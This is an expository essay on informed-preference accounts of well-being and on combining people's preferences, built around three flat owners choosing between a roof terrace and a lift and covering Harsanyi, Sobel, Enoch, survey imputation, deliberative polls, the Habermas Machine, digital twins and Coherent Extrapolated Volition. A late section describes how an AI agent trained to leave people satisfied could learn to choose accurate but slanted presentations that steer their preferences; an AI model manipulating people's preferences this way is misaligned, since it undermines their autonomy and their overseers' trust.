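Philosophers distinguish between structural rationality, which requires consistent preferences and good reasoning from the facts, and substantive rationality, which requires the right values. A standard example is a life spent counting blades of grass. Suppose Ana knows all the facts, reasons without error and still wants this life. Her preference is structurally rational, but it is irrational by the substantive standard because the life she wants is worthless.

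Greaves and Lederman allow only structural idealisation in a preference-satisfaction theory. If an idealisation removes Ana's preference on the grounds that grass-counting is objectively worthless, the theorist is relying on some other account of what is good for people, and has given up preference autonomy without admitting it. An agent could do the same by deciding that Ana would want the lift if she "really understood" the value of a building everyone can use. Unless it could name a fact she had missed, it would only be preferring its own values to hers.

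Harsanyi's conditions about facts and care are structural, but his condition about the person's state of mind is harder to classify. Rage and panic plainly interfere with reasoning, and love and enthusiasm may too. An agent that counted only calm prudence as a suitable state for choosing would discount the preferences of everyone who cares about adventure, and would thereby introduce a value judgment without acknowledging it.

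Even a purely structural standard does not settle how far a person's values may change. Greaves and Lederman note that some theorists require informed preferences to agree with the person's actual fundamental values. Others accept new fundamental values, as long as she would acquire them if she were informed and rational. Both groups would agree about Chloe's case, because she cares about her sleep throughout and only her beliefs about the terrace change. The pineapple case is harder, because the person may have wanted pleasant tastes all along and needed only to learn that pineapple has one, or tasting it might give her a new desire.

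According to Sobel, Donald Hubin counts only a person's actual intrinsic desires, meaning the things she already wants for their own sake. On this view, if she gets what she thought she wanted and it disappoints her, that is a sign she never intrinsically desired it.

The stricter view suits an agent that has to explain itself, because the agent could point to something Chloe already cares about and show her the fact that bears on it. If the agent instead allowed for changes in values, it could end up serving someone the actual person would not recognise. For example, Ana has no religious feeling but might become devout after vividly imagining a life of prayer, and the agent would then have to weigh the wishes of a devout Ana. However, the stricter view may undervalue goods a person has had no chance to care about, such as music for someone who has never heard any.

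### Agreement that rests on different beliefs

Facts matter to the group as well as to each member, because people can agree on a plan only because they disagree about the facts. Two men are considering a duel. For each of them winning has utility 1, not fighting 0 and losing −5. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, so each expects

$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times (-5) = 0.10$$

and both want to fight. But they cannot both be right, because their chances of winning add up to 170%. If *p* is the true probability that the first man wins, the duel is worth 6*p* − 5 to him and 1 − 6*p* to his opponent. It is good for the first man only if *p* is above 5/6, and good for the second only if *p* is below 1/6. Whatever *p* is, the two expected utilities add up to −4.

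The economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) explain why it matters for utilitarians in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. In 1955 Harsanyi proved a result about groups whose members all maximise expected utility using the same known probabilities. If the group's preferences also maximise expected utility, and match its members' preferences whenever they all agree, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. This result is one of the main arguments for adding up utilities, but Mongin showed in 1995 that it fails when people hold different beliefs.

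Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler repaired the theorem in 2004 by weakening the unanimity condition. The group must follow a preference that all its members share only when they also assign the same probabilities to the relevant events. The group's utility is then a weighted sum again, and its beliefs are a weighted average of the members' beliefs. The duel no longer has to go ahead, because the men disagree about who will win. With equal weights, the group gives each man a 50% chance of winning and an expected utility of −2.

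But people may also assign the same probability to an event because each lacks something the other knows. Pivato and Tchouante call this complementary ignorance. Suppose the owners' building has a leak that is equally likely to be in the attic, the bathroom or the cellar. Ana has checked the attic and Ben the cellar. Neither found a leak, and they haven't told each other. Ana now thinks the leak is equally likely to be in the bathroom or the cellar, and Ben thinks it is equally likely to be in the attic or the bathroom. A builder offers a repair that would be worth 3 to each of them if the leak is in the attic or the cellar, but would leave each of them 2 worse off if it is in the bathroom. Both put the chance that it is in the bathroom at 50%, so both expect a gain of 0.5 and want to accept. Even the weaker condition then requires the group to accept. But if they combined what they know,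 they would conclude that the leak is in the bathroom and that the repair would leave each of them 2 worse off.

Averaging their beliefs does not help, since it leaves the bathroom at 50% and gives the attic and the cellar 25% each. Franz Dietrich's version of the theorem (2021) uses a geometric average, which multiplies people's probabilities before taking a root and rescaling. Because Ana gives the attic a probability of zero and Ben gives the cellar zero, the group rules out both and is certain of the bathroom. That is the right answer here, but Pivato and Tchouante point out that different ways of combining beliefs suit different circumstances. They see no reason why one theorem should settle both what a group ought to believe and how it ought to weigh its members' interests.

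Their own result requires the group to follow unanimous preferences only in gambles where even people with very different beliefs nearly agree on the probabilities. An example is a bet on a distant decimal place of tomorrow's temperature, because almost any reasonable forecast makes each digit about equally likely. This condition is enough to prove that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and it lets the group settle its beliefs in some other way.

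An agent should therefore pool what people know before it combines their preferences. If Ana and Ben both want to take a dispute over the lift's running costs to arbitration because each is sure of winning, their agreement is weak evidence that arbitration would be good for them. But none of these theorems determines how much weight each person's preferences get in the sum.

### Whether one person could know all her possible lives

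Chloe needed only one fact, but a full-information account of well-being requires a version of each person who knows what every life open to her would be like. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this is unworkable.

Sobel's argument, as crazy88 and the co-author set it out, starts from the claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. In his example, someone who has had many kisses can't find out what the next one would have been like as her first. So an informed self who lived all her possible lives one after another would get a distorted view of the later ones.

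She might instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end. But her outlook would then be shaped by all those lives at once, and remembering a quiet village life from that outlook might be very unlike living it. Sobel adds that the process might drive her mad, or leave her so used to perfection that she thought her actual self would be better off dead.

He also objects that there would be too many informed selves. A person's outlook changes over time, so the informed Chloe of this year may give different advice from the informed Chloe of ten years from now. Combining their advice would mean weighing one Chloe's gain against another's loss, which is the problem the agent already has with Ana and Ben.

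Rosati also asks why Chloe should accept the authority of someone so different from herself. Beaulieu (1997) summarises one of Rosati's arguments in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. People have ideals about what kind of person to be, and these can conflict with their current motivations. A full-information account starts from the current motivations, so Rosati thinks it cannot deal properly with such ideals. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are themselves among her motivations. Rosati also relies on the view that nothing can make a person's life better unless she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) examines Rosati's five arguments for this view and concludes that none succeeds.

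Several replies to Sobel lower the standard of full information. *Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher Mark Murphy, who suggests that a theory might escape Sobel's criticisms if it required less. Sobel noted in 2009 that some well-known accounts do require less. Bernard Williams required only that people have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they imagine their options accurately. Others deny that living a life makes someone the best judge of it. In a comment on the post *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that if he were addicted to heroin he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he would not want anyone to treat that as a reason to give him some.

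Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should be guided by what people would want if, among other things, they knew everything the AI knew. The post defends a version of this in which many simulated versions of a person, each with a different history, vote and trade with one another. Each simulated version lives only one life, which avoids the problems with memory. But this also means that none of them knows all the lives. A commenter also asked why voting should settle conflicts within a person when few people accept it as the answer to conflicts between people.

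Sobel's argument is hardest to answer when the choice is between whole lives, such as becoming a nun or a soldier. Choosing between a lift and a terrace rarely requires such a comparison. Chloe could learn most of what she needs by spending a few nights in a flat below somebody else's terrace. In 2009 Sobel still thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available, although he considered the objections serious. The objections are a bigger problem for Harsanyi, because forming an extended preference requires Chloe to compare lives that include other people's tastes and character.

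### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) grants that informed desires may give the right answers, but asks what entitles a subjectivist to use them. A subjectivist thinks that a person's desires make things good for her and do not merely indicate what is good. Enoch compares desires to a watch. Putting in a fresh battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be correct and a new battery would be pointless. Similarly, he argues, it makes sense to improve a person's desires if they are a way of detecting what is good for her, but if they determine what is good for her, it is hard to see what the improvement is for.

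Enoch considers several justifications for relying on informed desires rather than actual ones. One is that informed desires better match our judgments about people's good. He says this is not enough, because a theorist could design many procedures with that result. Another is that people ordinarily trust their desires more when they understand the options. He finds this insufficient too. He thinks the best explanation of this habit is that people believe in an independent good and think information helps them find it. He concedes that his argument does not defeat subjectivists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

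Sobel replies that the facts in question are about the options. To test carefully which ice cream someone likes best, experimenters would have her cleanse her palate between flavours and would vary their order. They do this so that she reacts to what each flavour is actually like, and they need no prior opinion about which one she ought to prefer. A desire that rests on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for something else. Chloe, for example, wants a terrace as she imagines it, which nobody is offering her.

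This is convincing for Chloe, and it answers the complaint that subjectivists must be working backwards from answers they already want. It supports less than Harsanyi's full definition, though, because an accurate picture of the options doesn't guarantee the best state of mind for choosing. Someone can see exactly what the terrace would be like and still want it in a fit of enthusiasm. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey has since argued that subjectivism does call for idealised attitudes, but that both sides have misunderstood the role of the idealisation.

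An agent might be able to set these questions aside by treating informed preferences as evidence about people's good, as crazy88 and the co-author suggest, and leaving philosophers to say what that good consists in. It would then have a good reason to seek better information, as in Enoch's watch example. This approach is harder for Harsanyi to adopt, because if something other than preferences makes a life go well, it might also settle how Ana's gains compare with Ben's. There would then be less reason to look to extended preferences for the answer.

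### The order in which people learn the facts

Even if a person could hold all the relevant facts in mind, what she wanted might still depend on the order in which she learned them. An ideal reasoner who learns *A* and then *B* gives any hypothesis the same probability as if she had learned *B* and then *A*, but no such rule governs desires. Chloe might spend a lovely evening on a friend's terrace and then a bad night in the flat below it, and decide that such evenings justify the noise. If she had the same two experiences in reverse order, she might spend the evening thinking about whoever was trying to sleep downstairs.

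The ice cream experimenters deal with order effects by changing the order and checking whether the favourite stays the same. An agent could similarly consider many orders in which Chloe might learn the facts, and rely only on preferences that appear in all of them. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests a related approach to whole lives. If some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others would recommend another, we can reasonably conclude that neither life is better for her. That conflicts with completeness, which lottery utilities require, but it may be more accurate than a utility that depends on which flat Chloe visited first.

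Often the variation will not matter. With Ana's and Ben's numbers fixed, the lift has the larger sum unless Chloe's utility for the terrace exceeds her utility for the lift by more than 0.2. The bad night may leave her strongly in favour of the lift in one order and mildly in favour of the terrace in the other, and the agent would build the lift in both cases. Majority rule and the Borda count are more sensitive to the variation, because under either one the terrace wins if Chloe prefers it at all.

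## How informed preferences are estimated

The easiest way for the agent to learn what an informed Chloe would want is to tell her that the terrace would sit above her bedroom, give her a few days and ask again. But nobody can brief a whole electorate like this, an unconscious patient cannot answer, and some facts take years to understand. In such cases, somebody has to estimate what the person would have answered.

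### Imputing informed opinion from surveys

Many surveys record how much people know as well as what they want. In a hypothetical survey of thousands of flat owners, 70% of top-floor owners who have never seen a building plan would choose a roof terrace over a lift, compared with 30% of those who have seen one. Chloe lives on the top floor and has not seen a plan, so these results suggest that seeing one would cut her chance of preferring the terrace from 70% to 30%.

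The political scientist Larry Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed votes*, used this kind of reasoning to estimate how Americans would have voted in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had all been fully informed. In simplified form, his model is

$$P(i \text{ votes for } A) = \Phi\big(I_i \cdot X_i\beta_F + (1 - I_i) \cdot X_i\beta_U\big)$$

$X_i$ lists the characteristics of voter *i*, such as her age and income, and $I_i$ is her level of information, from 0 to 1. Bartels took the information levels from interviewers' ratings of the people they surveyed. $\beta_F$ holds the weights that connect characteristics with votes among fully informed people, and $\beta_U$ the weights for completely uninformed people. The function $\Phi$ turns a score into a probability, so a score of 0 gives 50% and 0.5 gives 69%. Bartels fitted both sets of weights to people's reported votes.

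Suppose a voter's characteristics give her a score of 0.5 with the informed weights and −0.5 with the uninformed ones, and her information level is 0.4. Her overall score is

$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times (-0.5) = -0.1$$

which means a 46% chance of voting for *A*. To estimate her informed vote, the researcher sets $I_i$ to 1 and leaves her characteristics alone. Her score rises to 0.5 and her chance of voting for *A* to 69%. Repeating this for every voter and averaging the results gives the outcome of an election with a fully informed electorate.

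Bartels found that individual voters' probabilities of voting for a candidate differed by about 10 percentage points, on average, from what they would have been if the voters were fully informed. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost 2 points better.

These results count against two reasons for thinking that voters' ignorance does little harm, namely that errors cancel out in a large electorate and that voters can get by on cues, such as what a politician knows about a group's food. The political scientist Samuel Popkin thought this was an easy test of whether a politician could relate to the group's concerns, and President Gerald Ford failed it when he bit into a tamale without removing the husk. Bartels replies in *How smart is the American voter?*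 that he has no idea whether Mexican American voters would have been right to conclude that Ford cared less about them than his rival Ronald Reagan did. He estimates that people's actual votes fell about halfway between fully informed votes and coin tosses.

Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied a similar method to policy questions in the 1988 and 1992 American election surveys. He found that polls can make the public look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would be if everyone were well informed. This is partly because some social groups know more about politics than others.

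The method's main weakness is that people who know more may differ in other ways. Owners who ask to see building plans may be fussier about noise to begin with, in which case showing Chloe the plans would change her mind less than the survey suggests. The regression can adjust for age and income, which the survey records, but not for fussiness. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, quotes the doubts of the political scientist Robert Erikson. Erikson noticed that Althaus's simulated public is keener on free markets and less keen on government services, yet more willing to pay taxes. Perhaps informed people accept that somebody has to pay for what the state already does, or perhaps the regression has picked up the opinions of the social circles in which people follow politics.

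"Fully informed" here describes people at the top of a survey's knowledge scale, who are still far from knowing what every life open to them would be like. The method also works better for electorates than for individuals. In the imaginary survey, 30% of the informed top-floor owners still want a terrace, and the data don't show whether Chloe would be one of them.

### Informing people through deliberation

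A deliberative poll avoids the regression by informing real people. In the format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample and invite its members to spend a weekend together. The participants read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, then answer the survey again. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the first deliberative poll, which brought about 300 people to Manchester in 1994 to discuss crime. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%.

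The second survey records what people actually want after they have learned something, but the weekend can also influence them in other ways. They may warm to the people in their group or want to seem reasonable in front of them. The organisers also decide which facts go into the briefing papers. Such weekends are expensive, which limits how many people can take part.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tried to make group discussion cheaper with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will agree. Each member of a group of about five writes a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second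 predicts how each member would rank them. The system then holds an election using the predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show. Members rank these drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to revise the statement. Its voting rule prevents near-copies of a statement from affecting the outcome, as they did under the Borda count in the example of the three lift quotes.

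More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as the mediator, and had some training and the promise of a bonus for statements the group preferred. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. These groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues found that the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other grew by about 8 percentage points on average, but did not grow in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

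The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity and several other respects. The participants discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

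Greater agreement does not show that anyone was better informed. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the machine does not check facts, so a group whose members share a mistake can agree on a statement that contains it. If the three owners used the machine and none of them knew where the terrace would go, it might produce a statement in favour of the terrace. It would help only if one of them already knew the missing fact. For example, Ben might mention Chloe's bedroom in his criticism of the first draft, and she would then learn about it from the revised one.

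The machine also weights people's opinions relative to each other. Measured by text similarity, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which matched the average size of the minority, and 0.36 in the revised statements. Tessler and colleagues consider the extra weight an advantage because they see it as protection against a tyranny of the majority, though nobody set the figure in advance.

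*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the same system, explains why the system combines people's rankings and ignores how strongly they feel. Adding up strengths of preference would reward people who exaggerate, and it would assume that strengths can be compared directly between people, which the essay calls questionable. The essay also warns that the model may predict rankings less accurately for some people, such as those who do not write in standard English, which would make their votes in the simulated election less likely to reflect their actual preferences.

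### Asking for reasons

The agent needs to know why Chloe wants a terrace to tell which facts matter to her. If she says that she wants somewhere quiet to sit in the evening, it can tell that noise matters. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes collecting people's values in this way and using them to guide language models.

A chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult request, such as a girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and asks what a model should pay attention to in order to answer it well. The chatbot summarises the participant's reply on a "values card". Participants then read short stories about someone who moved from acting on one card to acting on another, and say whether that person became wiser. Their judgements form a "moral graph", in which each link runs from one card to another that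 participants consider wiser in a particular context. The model should then follow the values judged wisest for the situation it is in.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans. About 89% felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair. Cards from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had set up the system to treat these people as experts.

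The graph records which changes of values people say they would regard as growth, which a survey or a twin of Chloe would miss. However, the participants as a group judge which values are wiser. If most of them thought it wiser to care about neighbours than about quiet evenings, the graph would rank Chloe's value lower even if she knew all the facts and still disagreed. That would be a substantive correction of her values, which preference-satisfaction theorists like Greaves and Lederman do not allow.

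### Predicting one person's answers

Relatives often have to decide for patients who cannot decide for themselves, and doctors usually ask them to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates separately answered questions about treatment in imagined illnesses. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had picked them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

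Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore suggested a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar patients say they want. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and other records. Both would predict what the patient would say, but a patient can be wrong about a treatment, as Chloe is about the terrace.

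Researchers now build similar models of healthy people, which they call digital twins. They give a language model a person's answers to many questions and ask it to answer new ones as she would. Since people do not always give the same answers twice, researchers often divide the twin's accuracy by the share of answers the person repeats when she retakes the survey. If she repeats 80% of her answers and her twin matches 68% of her answers, the twin's normalised accuracy is 0.85.

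The best-known twins come from Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who interviewed their subjects at length. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins given the interview and survey answers reached a normalised accuracy of 0.86 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Twins given only demographics, such as age and sex, reached 0.74. The score was 0.66 on economic games, where people decide what to do with money, a task closer to the owners' decision than answering an attitude survey.

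*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that most of the twins' apparent accuracy did not come from knowledge of the individual. Twins with a full record of the person scored 0.748, where 1 is a perfect match, while twins with only demographics scored 0.746 and random answers scored 0.629. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires. Many models stayed close to what people in general would answer, which kept their average error low without capturing anything particular to the person. The clearest exception was OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and only for some traits. Newer models may do better, but they would need to beat the same baselines.

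Being right about a group is a different achievement from being right about its members. Suppose 60% of owners in a city want a terrace and 40% want a lift. A model that assigns "terrace" to a random 60% of them gets the city exactly right, but it is right about an individual only

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$$

of the time. A model that predicts "terrace" for everybody is right about 60% of individuals and badly wrong about the city. A company that wants to know how many terraces to build should choose the first model. The agent in Ana's building needs to know which owners want what, and neither is much use to it.

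A twin can also leave some questions to the person. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) built twins of people who answer surveys for pay, and let a twin reply only when its confidence was above 75%. The twins answered 51.1% of the questions and left the rest to the humans. On a seven-point scale, their average error was 1.22 points over all questions and 0.97 on those above the confidence threshold. That improvement is fairly small given that the twins left about half the questions unanswered, and an error of one point can turn a mild preference for the terrace into indifference.

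In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue that a representative can use different words from the person it represents, as long as the group's decision leaves people as well off, by their own standards, as if they had taken part themselves. Representatives should be tested under a range of decision procedures, since a single procedure can hide mistakes. For example, a representative that mistakenly repeated Ben's dishonest ranking would change the Borda result but not the majority vote.

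Jarrett and colleagues used data from 2,290 participants in the Habermas Machine to train language models to predict, from each person's opinion, how that person would criticise the first draft. They then gave the mediator these criticisms in place of the real ones. Participants' agreement with the resulting statements, as predicted by a separate model, fell little or not at all even when trained models replaced the whole group. Untrained models caused a clear drop.

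In one example, a participant wrote in her criticism that a wealth tax should not be so severe that rich people leave the country, and the larger trained model made the same point. But she also mentioned that she had said this earlier, so the model may only have repeated an opinion it had already read. The smaller trained model wrote that it agreed with the draft, which it said captured the nuances well, but almost anyone might have written that. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that no participants judged whether their model representatives spoke for them. They intend the models for simulations and do not recommend them as substitutes for people in real decisions.

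### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The most ambitious proposal for estimating informed preferences, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), covers all of humanity. It describes a superintelligent AI that would act on people's informed wishes where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him, and the same is true of building Chloe's terrace.

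The AI would extrapolate people's wishes in several ways:

- It would ask what they would want if they knew more, as Fred would want box B.
- It would ask what they would want if they thought faster or better, and so noticed simpler ways to get what they were after.
- It would ask what they would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI would leave out the wish to kill.
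- It would ask what they would want if they had "grown up farther together", because people's values develop through contact with others.
- It would count only those desires that people would want it to count.

Harsanyi would also ignore Fred's hatred of Steve, but his reason is that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill. Yudkowsky's reason depends on Fred's own ideals, so it would not apply to someone who was content to hate.

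He also names three signs that an extrapolation has become unreliable. "Spread" means a person's wishes could go several ways. "Muddle" means the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Chloe's switch to the lift is a short-distance extrapolation, because she would agree as soon as she heard about her bedroom. Concluding that Ana would become devout after imagining a life of prayer would be a much longer-distance extrapolation.

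When people's extrapolated wishes differ, the AI considers how strong and clear the wishes are, as well as how many people share them. Yudkowsky says a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might be countered by a strong and clear preference of 10%. The AI needs more agreement to bring about a specific outcome than to prevent one, and it should keep options open where humanity's future choices are unpredictable. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess.

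This kind of caution suits a machine that might otherwise make sweeping changes to the world by mistake, but in a smaller dispute it can leave everyone worse off. When informed, all three owners would rather fund either project than leave the money in the bank, but Ana wants the terrace and the other two want the lift. An agent that waited for them to agree on one project would leave the money in the bank. If it instead let strong preferences outweigh weak ones, it would again need unit comparisons.

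Yudkowsky's essay opens with a warning that it would soon be out of date, followed by a note that it had become so within two days. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately, and thought the essay had confused a procedure for setting an AI's first goals with a description of a good world to live in. In a later article on the website Arbital, he described the idea as too complicated for the first advanced AI that anyone builds, but still a possible target for a later one.

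### What the estimates are checked against

Researchers can score a method only against something they can observe:

| Method | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|
| Statistical imputation | No direct check, since no fully informed electorate exists |
| Habermas Machine | Participants' rankings and ratings of the statements |
| Moral graph | Participants' reports that they felt represented and found the result fair |
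| Digital representatives | People's written criticisms, and agreement as predicted by a model |
| Digital twins | The same people's survey answers |
| Medical surrogates | Patients' answers about imagined illnesses |

None of these is a person's informed preference. A perfect twin of Chloe would say she wants the terrace, because that is what Chloe says, and its answer would be scored as correct even though it repeats her mistake. The agent could describe the bedroom to the twin and ask again, but the twin's score on ordinary questions is weak evidence that it would respond to this information as Chloe would.

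Experiments that change the situation and record how people respond come closer to what the agent needs, which is a prediction of how Chloe would respond to new information. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins built from Twin-2K-500, a dataset with more than 500 answers from each person, predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, or about 88% of the accuracy that people's own consistency would allow. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers tested in such experiments.

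An agent can test its estimate directly when the missing fact is easy to explain. Before it tells Chloe about her bedroom, the agent can record its prediction that she will switch to the lift, and then see whether she does. It could test its method this way on many people who are available before using it for someone who is not. This would not work for Yudkowsky's long-distance extrapolations, since nobody can turn Ana into the person she would be if she had grown up farther and ask her what she wants.

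### Separating values from mistakes

Even a complete record of everything Chloe has done would not show which of her choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function *R*, which represents what she values, and a planner *p*, which represents how she turns values into actions:

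$$\pi = p(R)$$

An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi$. Chloe's choice of the terrace fits values that put terraces first, combined with a planner that reasons perfectly. It also fits values that put sleep first, combined with a planner that lacks a fact, or values that put the terrace last, combined with a planner that always chooses the worst option. All these pairs predict the same behaviour, so watching her longer cannot rule any of them out.

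When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this is not enough here, because some absurd pairs of values and rationality are about as simple as any pair can be. In one, Chloe is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does, so an observer who adopted it would conclude that she has never made a mistake.

So the observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and cannot derive them from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. If Chloe hears about her bedroom and says "Oh no, I had no idea", almost anyone would conclude that she had made a mistake rather than acquired a new taste. The agent can reasonably conclude the same, but its conclusion depends on how it interprets regret, and it should be able to say so if Chloe objects.

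The methods above all rely on such assumptions. The regression attributes any difference between informed people and similar uninformed ones to information. The moral graph counts a change of values as an improvement when enough participants call it wiser. Better data would make the estimates more precise but would not show that these assumptions are right.

### Informing people without steering them

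An agent that informs people can also influence them, and its training may give it an incentive to do so. Suppose developers train it to leave the owners satisfied. To inform Chloe about the terrace, it could show her photographs of summer evenings or play her a recording of footsteps. Both would be accurate, but the agent might learn to use whichever makes her want what it can most easily deliver.

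Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight definitions of what it would mean to serve someone whose preferences an AI system can change. The system might, for example, go by the preferences she has at the start, at the end, or at each moment. Each definition either can give the system an incentive to influence people in ways they would not want, or makes it so cautious that it does little good. If the agent goes by Chloe's initial preferences, it keeps serving her mistake about the terrace, but if it goes by her final ones, it has an incentive to shape them.

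Tessler and colleagues tested for this kind of influence in their citizens' assembly by checking whether groups moved towards a position more often when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no significant link. This is somewhat reassuring, but the estimated effect was towards the machine's position, and the assembly was small enough that a modest influence could have gone unnoticed. The rise in agreement could have come from learning or from persuasion, since both would have had the same result.

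An agent can reduce the problem by having one system, with no stake in which project wins, choose and present the facts while another combines the owners' answers. The first system could also vary the order of the photographs and the recording, as the ice cream experimenters varied the flavours, to check that the answers don't just reflect how it presented the facts.

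## Harsanyi's extended preferences

Even with all three owners informed, the choice between the terrace and the lift depends on how large Ana's unit is compared with Ben's and Chloe's. From here on, *k* stands for the size of her unit instead of Ben's, with the other two both set at 1. The totals are then

$$\text{terrace: } k + 0.6 \qquad \text{lift: } 0.4k + 2$$

and the terrace wins as soon as *k* exceeds 7/3, or about 2.33. Learning more about noise or running costs will not tell the agent whether *k* is 1 or 3. Harsanyi proved two theorems about adding up utilities, and only one of them offers a way to find *k*.

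### The aggregation theorem

The theorem that Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved about groups starts from three premises, here in the form that Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives them:

- The ranking of lotteries as better or worse overall obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
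- The ranking of lotteries as better or worse for each person obeys them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The conclusion is that a weighted sum of the individuals' lottery utilities represents the overall ranking:

$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i u_i(x), \qquad w_i > 0$$

The weighted sum follows from the premises. By the third premise, two lotteries that are equally good for each owner are equally good overall, so overall utility can depend only on the three owners' expected utilities. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between two projects. Each owner's expected utility is then midway between her utilities for the two projects, and by the first premise the overall utility must also be midway between the overall utilities of the two projects. Only a weighted sum, plus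 a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, always behaves this way.

Maximin fails this test. If one project gives Ana a utility of 1 and Ben 0, and another does the reverse, maximin scores both at 0. A coin toss between them gives each owner an expected utility of 0.5, so maximin applied to expected utilities scores the toss at 0.5 instead of 0, the midpoint of the two projects' scores.

But the premises require only that the weights be positive. An agent satisfies all three premises whether it sets *k* to 1 and builds the lift or sets *k* to 3 and builds the terrace, which then scores 3.6 to the lift's 3.2. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi's theorems establish at most weighted utilitarianism, although Harsanyi seemed to claim more.

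### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's other argument, which he published in 1953 and developed in a 1977 book, is about what an impartial observer would choose. The observer knows what each option would mean for everyone, but has to choose as if she were equally likely to turn out to be any of the people affected. If she turns out to be Ben, she gets Ben's tastes as well as his flat. Harsanyi took this to describe the moral point of view, since someone who might be anyone has no reason to favour one person's interests over another's. William Vickrey had independently proposed a similar argument in 1945.

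The argument needs an extended utility function *v*, which gives a number to every pair of a situation and a person. The observer's preferences over lotteries between these pairs must obey the axioms of expected utility theory, as must each person's own ranking. There is also a condition that whenever the observer is certain to be a particular person, she ranks the options as that person does. With three owners, the value of an option *x* to her is then

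$$V(x) = \tfrac{1}{3}\,v(x, \text{Ana}) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,v(x, \text{Ben}) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,v(x, \text{Chloe})$$

which is average utility. In a passage that *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes, he calls this average the "actuarial value" of the observer's prospects. Harsanyi points out that maximising the average comes to the same thing as maximising the total when the number of people is fixed, as it is here.

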